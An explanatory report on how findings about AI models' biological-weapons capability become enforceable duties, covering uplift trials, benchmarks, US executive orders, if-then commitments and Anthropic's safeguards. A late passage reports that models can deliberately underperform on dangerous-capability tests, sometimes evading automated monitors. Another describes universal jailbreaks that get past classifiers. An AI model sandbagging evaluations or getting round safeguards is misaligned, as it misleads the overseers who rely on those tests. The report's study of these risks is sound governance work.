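# How findings about AI models' biological weapons capability become enforceable duties

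## From a test result to a legal duty

AI developers, government institutes and private laboratories test advanced AI models to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a dangerous field. The results are often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

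Those companies acted mostly on policies that they had written themselves and could rewrite. Whether a company has to act becomes the important question when it would rather not. If a model turns out to be able to help make a biological weapon, or its developer cannot rule this out, what must happen next depends on who interprets the test and whether anyone outside the company can enforce an obligation.

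### Six links from test to consequence

The path from a test to a consequence has six links, and a different person or institution can hold each one.

| Link | What happens | Who can hold the role |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Someone tests the model | The developer, or an outside tester |
| Threshold finding | Someone decides whether the results put the model over a line | The developer, an auditor or a regulator |
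| Decision | Someone chooses whether and how to release the model | Usually the developer's executives or board; a regulator, where the law requires permission |
| Duty | An obligation limits that choice | The developer owes it, under a promise, contract, statute or executive order |
| Enforcement | Someone penalises or stops a developer that ignores the duty | A contract partner, a regulator or a court |
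| Review | Someone checks later whether the finding and the response were right | The developer, an auditor, a regulator or a court |

A weak step between a test result and a legal duty can undermine an otherwise strict rule. For example, heavy fines achieve little if the developer alone decides whether its model has reached the threshold that triggers the duty.

Tests aim to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Developers rarely start by measuring it directly, because that takes volunteers, laboratories and a lot of time. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a staged approach in which only more capable models need the more demanding tests. A developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it considers safe.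 If the new model is stronger, the developer tests it for particular skills, such as laboratory technique, that experts think are the main obstacles for most would-be attackers. If the model can supply those skills, the developer can ask novices to attempt a long simulation of the real work, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. Outside testers can also do this work. The two main government testers are CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, and UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute.

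Someone then has to compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or other duties should begin. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, along with the tests they will run and the responses they promise. A threshold finding is a decision that a model has crossed a threshold, or that nobody can rule out that it has. The finding is precautionary if the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it cannot show otherwise, as the companies did in 2025.

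The next decision concerns safeguards and release conditions. Safeguards limit misuse or theft, and include refusals, monitoring, user vetting, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Release conditions determine whether the developer makes the model available internally, to vetted users, to the public through a service, or as weights that anyone can download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies, for instance if attackers could easily get a substitute for one of them. Keeping a model off the market does not remove the danger, because a thief can still take its weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats a model that can help design dangerous pathogens as a concern from the moment it exists, which means that testing has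 to come before deployment.

### One ambiguous result and three possible judges

Suppose a company called Halyard has trained a model called Tern. (The company, model and numbers are fictional.) Halyard's safety framework sets a threshold at an uplift of 15 percentage points on a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for part of a weapons project. Real frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, as Bengio and colleagues note.

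Halyard recruits 120 people with no laboratory background. Half can use the internet, and the other half can use the internet and Tern. Nine of the 60 without Tern finish the exercise (15%), compared with 14 of the 60 with it (23%). The measured uplift is about 8 points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly −6 to +22 points. That range includes both zero and the 15-point threshold, so the trial has not shown that Tern helps at all or that its uplift is below the threshold. Halyard could reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, but it would need about 470 people in each group, and the launch is in six weeks.

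If Halyard itself makes the finding, the outcome depends mostly on how its own framework words the threshold. Halyard can release Tern with ordinary safeguards if the threshold applies when tests show 15 points of uplift, but it must make a precautionary finding and use stronger safeguards if the threshold applies unless tests rule out 15 points. Halyard may also have a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer consider what rivals have already released when setting its own safeguards, and a rival may well have released something similar. The employees who interpret the data also know the launch date, which could influence their judgment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the people who assess a model from the people who build it and making clear who is accountable for the decision. That probably helps, though both groups still work for Halyard.

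An outside auditor has no launch to protect, and might well conclude from the same data that Halyard cannot rule out that Tern has crossed the threshold. The effect of that opinion depends on the auditor's contract and on what Halyard has publicly promised. If the contract provides only for a confidential report to the board, the board can read the report and release Tern anyway. If Halyard has publicly promised to hold back any model that fails its audit, the board must delay the launch or openly break that promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes regular third-party assessment of the leading companies, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks, and no established way to validate a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

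An auditor who checks Tern against Halyard's 15-point threshold may also never ask whether that threshold is sensible. Real frameworks have this problem too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for third-party validation of its risk models, because the company consults outside experts on them but approves them internally.

A regulator's finding can carry legal force, so Halyard can challenge it in court. Tern's interval runs from below zero to 22 points, so the result can't establish whether the model is over or under the threshold. Halyard therefore loses if the statute requires it to show that Tern is under the threshold, and wins if the regulator has to show that Tern is over it. The burden of proof decides a case like this, even though the model and the danger are the same either way, so a capability rule is incomplete if the legislature doesn't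 assign that burden.

### Where a duty comes from

A voluntary promise, a contract, a statute or an emergency executive order can oblige Halyard to act on a finding. They differ in who can enforce them and how easy they are to undo.

A company can quickly make or withdraw a voluntary promise. Breaking one mostly brings embarrassment, although a company that publicly misdescribes its practices may also violate consumer-protection law. A contract is stronger because the other party can sue over a breach, but normally no one else can. A developer has contracts with its customers and may have one with a government testing institute, but the people a biological attack would harm are not parties to these contracts.

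A statute binds companies that never agreed to it, and it can give a regulator the power to inspect, fine or prohibit. It can also turn a promise into a duty by requiring a company to follow the framework it published. But major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month.

An emergency executive order is much quicker. A president signs it using powers Congress has already granted for national defence or emergencies, and companies can face binding demands within weeks. But the order cannot exceed those powers, and the next president can cancel it. The United States has tried both this route and voluntary promises, with rather different outcomes.

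### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to red-team their models, meaning that testers would act as attackers, and to give significant attention to ways the models could lower barriers to developing biological weapons. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights and to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations they could responsibly disclose. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and Apple joined in July 2024.

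These promises covered measurement and some disclosure, but they set no capability threshold and specified no response to a bad result. A company that found a serious biological capability would have had to decide for itself what to do next.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero does not prove neglect, because companies have good reasons to keep security practices quiet, they had not promised to publish them, and some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own. The scores do show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company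 had kept its word, and the White House had set up no mechanism to find out.

### Executive Order 14110 and the counting of operations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that could easily be modified to do so (Federal Register, 2023). One example was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing such models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team results, including any from tests on biological weapons.

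So a company with alarming results had a legal duty to report them, but nothing in the reporting section obliged it to delay or restrict the model. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly notifications in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), with 30 days for companies to answer follow-up questions. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, by subpoena if necessary, in support of national defence. Officials would use the answers to judge whether the government needed to do more.

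A reporting duty has to identify who must report, preferably before the model is finished, and a definition based on capability cannot do that. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold was aimed at biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. The separate treatment makes sense because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in its own area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

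Compute, as people in the field call this quantity, is appealing because a developer can work it out from a hardware plan. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, so they reach 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defended the measure as practical because regulators can know the number early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability. Heim wanted it only as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve notification and proper evaluation. Other lawmakers also chose countable triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and the $100 million training cost in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

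*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), however, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, and concludes that a compute threshold should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. It has also become easier to stay under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, or let a model do more computing each time it answers a question, which does not count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that does more computing per answer, which would put the second model below both the American and the European thresholds.

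A capability trigger closes that gap but brings back Tern's problem, since somebody has to run the tests and interpret them before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The US government has nonetheless moved in this direction. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarking to determine which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though the benchmarking measures cyber capability rather than biological capability.

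By then President Trump had long since revoked the earlier order. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), issued on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind that duty, stayed in force, so a later president could presumably impose a similar duty without a new law. The voluntary commitments were never enforceable, but Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo them.

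### If-then commitments

Neither the promises nor the order specified what a developer must do after a bad result. If-then commitments are promises or rules meant to specify this in advance, in the form "if a model can do X, then we must do Y". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the idea with Holden Karnofsky in 2023, and companies first published policies of this kind late that year. Karnofsky explained the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

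The main example there concerns a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "if" is that a model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

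Part of the commitment's appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can support it because they expect it to take effect soon, and people who doubt that such models will ever arrive can support it because, if they are right, it will require little beyond testing. It also handles uncertainty better than a bare threshold does. Karnofsky thought that testers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so he recommended a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that a model is getting close. With a buffer, a measured 8 points might be enough to trigger Halyard's safeguards, without proof of 15.

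The obvious weakness of these commitments is that a company that holds back a model may lose ground to a competitor that made no promise. The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that early commitments can include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building something more capable. Such commitments have spread anyway. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Karnofsky did not expect promises alone to keep the risk low. He saw them as prototypes, to be followed by industry standards and outside audits and then by regulation, perhaps two years on, in about September 2026. By then, California and the European Union had put parts of the idea into law.

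## What laboratory trials and benchmarks can establish

An if-then rule can bind someone only after somebody has established that its condition is met. For biological weapons, an experiment in which volunteers tried to build one would be dangerous and illegal, so testers use substitutes. These are mainly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or computer tasks for the model, and uplift trials like the fictional Halyard's. The leading models of 2025 looked alarming on benchmarks, but the largest uplift trial of those models found no clear effect. If a legislature writes only one kind of evidence into a law, that choice therefore largely determines which models the law will cover.

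### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, about practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which presents a new model's test results. Yet by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, as one of the researchers behind the later laboratory trial recalls in an essay for METR (2026).

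Until about then, developers could use benchmarks like this as rule-out tests, in which a low score is strong evidence of safety. A model that gives worse laboratory advice than an ordinary specialist probably can't guide a novice through difficult virology. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model can answer the questions correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

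A low score can change a regulator's estimate of danger much more than a high score, as an invented example shows. Say a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives dangerous help. On the benchmark, 99% of dangerous models would beat the experts, but so would 80% of harmless ones. If the model scores below the experts, the regulator's estimate should fall from 20% to about 1%. If it scores above them, the estimate should rise only to about 24%. Once every new model beats the experts, harmless or not, the regulator learns nothing from the score. Such a benchmark is called saturated, and METR's essay reports that models now beat most new biology benchmarks within months.

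Government testing shows the same pattern. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. Biologists with PhDs scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and the best have since exceeded it by up to 60%. Every frontier model the institute tested also beat the experts at troubleshooting experiments, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. Models had been weak on troubleshooting questions with images, but they passed the experts on those too in mid-2025. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a small loop of DNA) from start to finish.

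In October 2026 the institute turned to specialised biology tools in two publications. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose agents can reconstruct such tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer gains less safety by keeping a tool private. In the other publication, AISI found that removing hazardous data before training makes an openly released protein model safer, though further training may undo the benefit. The institute also sends findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so it probably knows more than it has published.

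Testers can respond to saturation by writing harder benchmarks, some of which now test what models can do as well as what they know. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one that gives AI agents practical computer tasks and compares them with PhD biologists who can also code. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but performed less consistently on tasks that needed creativity. A low score on a test this hard would again be reassuring, at least until newer models are released. But these benchmarks test models working alone at a computer, while capability thresholds usually concern what a person could do with a model's help.

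### An eight-week trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct public evidence on that question. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

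The five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They began with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, and went on to growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included unnecessary items. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the number of people in each group who completed the three central tasks.

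Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

The interval is this wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

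Whether a result like this clears a model depends on how a rule measures uplift. The same counts give a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7. Halyard could fairly argue that such a trial had ruled out an effect as large as its 15-point threshold. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly takes the result as grounds for "some confidence there was not a large effect". But if the threshold were doubling a novice's chances, the trial would have been inconclusive, since doubling 6.6% adds only about seven points. The ratio is arguably the better measure for a rare and catastrophic crime, because it shows how many times more people could succeed.

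The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, which just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These analyses deserve less weight than the main outcome, partly because the researchers chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, but it would be odd for chance alone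 to favour the models so consistently.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but did help a little. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. The tasks were separate and in places simplified, so completing them all would not show that someone could carry out a real project. But many participants used the models clumsily, and better tools or more practice could make the same models more useful. The researchers therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design.

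### Knowledge on a screen and work at a bench

The usual explanation for the gap between the benchmarks and the trial is tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and struggle to put into words, such as telling healthy cells from sick ones. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what someone does with their hands. Benchmarks also overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

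Novices do much better with models when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. UK AISI likewise found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from such results that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

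That reading would be reassuring if hands-on skill explained most of the failures in the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which starts with a purely computational step: choosing which pieces of DNA to join, and how. Of the 60 people with models who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners.

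Many participants therefore failed because the models gave them bad advice, before any lack of manual skill could stop them. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This considerably weakens the case that the trial had revealed a lasting barrier, but it does not prove that a new group of novices would do better. The people who chose the right pieces may have been more able, and the 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right pieces.

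*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. It relies on the informed judgement of SecureBio's scientists, based on their laboratory experience, rather than on measurement. UK AISI reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they could look for it. Until UK AISI publishes its studies in detail, the Boston trial deserves more weight as evidence about mid-2025 models.

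The trial deserves much less weight as evidence about current models. Participants used models from the summer of 2025, and developers had moved on to newer ones by the time the researchers published in February 2026. A physical skill like keeping cells alive changes slowly, so the trial's baseline for unaided novices should stay useful for years. But its estimate of how much AI adds depends on the quality of the AI's advice, which has already improved. The trial also covered only novices. METR points out in its essay that a trial of expert teams working on new designs would be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

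### Showing that a model is dangerous

In a rule-in test, unlike a rule-out test, a positive result is strong evidence that the danger is real, while a negative result may mean little. Amazon's method is a good example. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a decision rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which the researchers tried on an unreleased model. They had 527 people with limited scientific training write attack plans, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had been written with the model.

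Under the rule, a model provides "material uplift" only if it improves some score by at least a tenth of the scale and the improvement is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both conditions must hold both for people who plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to revise a plan they have already made. In biology, the experts judged the instruction to be of expert quality in 19% of cases, above the researchers' 10% threshold for expert-level help, but the plans showed no material uplift. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and Amazon added safeguards in that area and retested the model before wider release.

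Each condition added to a rule like this makes false alarms rarer but makes it more likely that a real danger will be missed. Strict rules make sense when the aim is to be sure before declaring a model dangerous, but they are a poor way to declare a model safe, because a real but smaller effect can fail a strict test. Gupta and colleagues distinguish early warning signals from confirmed findings, and a law would need to do the same.

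The Boston trial has this limitation too. Say the regulator from before now thinks there is a 20% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of success. If it does, the trial has a 36% chance of detecting the effect and a 64% chance of missing it. If the model has no effect, the trial will correctly show no significant effect about 95% of the time. A finding of no significant effect should therefore lower the regulator's estimate from 20% to about 14%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial was more likely to detect, the same starting estimate would fall to about 7%.

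Ruling out uplift can take hundreds more participants, as Halyard found, and it also requires the model to perform at its full ability. UK AISI and others have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capability when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitors. By late 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of models doing this unprompted, but undetected underperformance would make a test wrongly appear to rule out uplift.

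### What each mistake costs

If a legal duty depends on a test result, a false alarm imposes that duty on the developer of a harmless model. The developer loses time and money, and scientists lose help with legitimate work, since the abilities being tested can also serve drug and vaccine research. Overly strict filters refuse ordinary biology questions. A missed danger leaves a model without the safeguards it needs, possibly until someone misuses it. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, though he said that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

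How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the harm from a false alarm. If M is the harm from a missed danger, F is the harm from a false alarm, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then the duty is worth imposing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when p is above about 2%. The 14% that remained after the inconclusive trial and the 7% are both well above that threshold.

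No one can measure M, the harm from a missed danger, for a catastrophe that has never happened, and anyone who sets it high enough can justify restricting every model. F, the harm from a false alarm, is easier to estimate and varies a great deal with the duty. Extra monitoring of biology questions does relatively little harm. Forcing a company to withdraw a model that millions of people use does far more, so a missed danger might be only three times as bad as a false alarm. The regulator would then need to be 25% sure that the model is dangerous, and a benchmark result that left the estimate at 24% would not be enough. A single capability threshold cannot reflect these differences, so a sensible law would require different evidence for different duties.

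### Whether a trigger should wait for a trial

There is a decent case for requiring trial evidence before a duty applies. Experts who knew the benchmark scores expected models to more than double the share of novices who finished, from 12% to 27%, but the trial showed no sign of this. A duty based on their expectations in 2025 would have rested on an effect that was at best much smaller than they thought. According to METR's essay, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A company facing an expensive duty can reasonably ask for a measurement of the effect the law is meant to address.

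Trials like this take too long to run before each model's launch. This one took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Halyard had six weeks, which was too short for even the eight weeks of laboratory work. If a law required a trial of each model before any duty applied, developers could release a model and replace it before the first result came in.

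Trials could become faster and more frequent. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial costs little once participants are recruited. METR's essay identifies skilled staff as the main shortage and proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering models released in between. Each trial would help testers work out what a benchmark score means for real people. But between trials, the public would rely for a few months on benchmarks that no longer rule out danger. The essay accepts this reliance for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can tighten the safeguards later, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely.

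The argument for waiting for trial results is weakest for ordinary safeguards. These take months to build, so a company that starts only after a bad result will be late. They also cost relatively little if the concern proves unfounded. An inconclusive test is enough to justify them, and several developers acted on that basis in 2025. Waiting makes more sense for expensive duties such as withdrawing a model. A reassuring result could also justify relaxing safeguards, as long as the trial tested the current model and had enough participants to rule out the uplift in question. Downloadable weights are the exception because a developer cannot recall them after a bad result. Any trial has to come before their release, even if that delays the release.

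## Anthropic's biological thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the developers that acted on inconclusive evidence in 2025. Its case is easier to follow than most because it published its tests, most of the limits it had set for them, and the results. It then rewrote the policy behind the decision, and by the summer of 2026 it was judging more capable models against thresholds that were worded differently and had fewer fixed consequences.

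### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for defences that would hold up against sophisticated attackers, though not against states.

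A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic explained when it announced the new safeguards that its policy also required them for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on Anthropic, and an unclear result was enough to trigger the duty.

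Anthropic described most of its evaluations as rule-out tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and behaviour. The evaluation most like Halyard's trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

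| Test | Limit set by Anthropic | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% indicates it | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
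| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| General laboratory questions | Match people on all four sets | Three of four |

These results were mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the danger level on one virology task, but on the planning trial it stayed within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant made critical mistakes. Opus 4 beat the virologists, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic gave no formula for combining the results, so weighing them required judgment.

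Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, and the size of the trial supports that decision. The company reported a margin of 13 points on each group's average. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 but falls well short of 5.

The experts' impressions also counted. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days, with no numerical limit to apply. They concluded that it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers thought Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

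Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it tested at the same time, under ASL-2. People who used it scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group. But its scores on the two virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, fell in the middle range where Anthropic's own limits called for more evaluation, and it too scored higher than the virologists. The thresholds evidently affected Anthropic's decisions, since it treated the two models differently, but applying them to either model took a good deal of judgement.

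Anthropic had also decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next frontier model even if it had not established that they were necessary. The tests on Opus 4 therefore supported a decision it had already largely made, and the safeguards were ready by then. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if later evidence showed that the model did not need them. A year later, it was still using the main safeguards on all its recent frontier models.

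### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited requests, harmless requests, and legitimate requests that come close to prohibited ones.

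The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic focused on these because the experts it consulted thought a weapons project would need help over a long period, so one leaked fact would add little. The company also monitors conversations after they happen, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research. Testers still found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for them.

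Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For instance, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A model's weight files are so large that this limit would give staff time to notice a theft.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective from 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders and any insiders whom a state had compromised from the standard. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its list of the policy's versions. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which few employees could affect by stealing a model. That is a fair argument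 about amateurs, but the revision also shows how easily a company can adjust its own standard when a deadline is close.

### What version 3 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the central promise of the 2023 policy, that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level.

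Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now distinguishes between measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Its quick biology tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high, and neither did a long laboratory trial it had supported. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the requirements it had sketched for later levels. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

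The ambiguity seems a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, because the old policy handled ambiguity quite well. An unclear result led Anthropic to add safeguards to Opus 4, which it says it built at reasonable cost. The security argument is stronger. If no company can resist the best state hackers, a company that promises to pause until it can might be promising to stop altogether. But this argument is mostly about theft, and Anthropic had shown it could improve its defences against misuse without anyone else's agreement.

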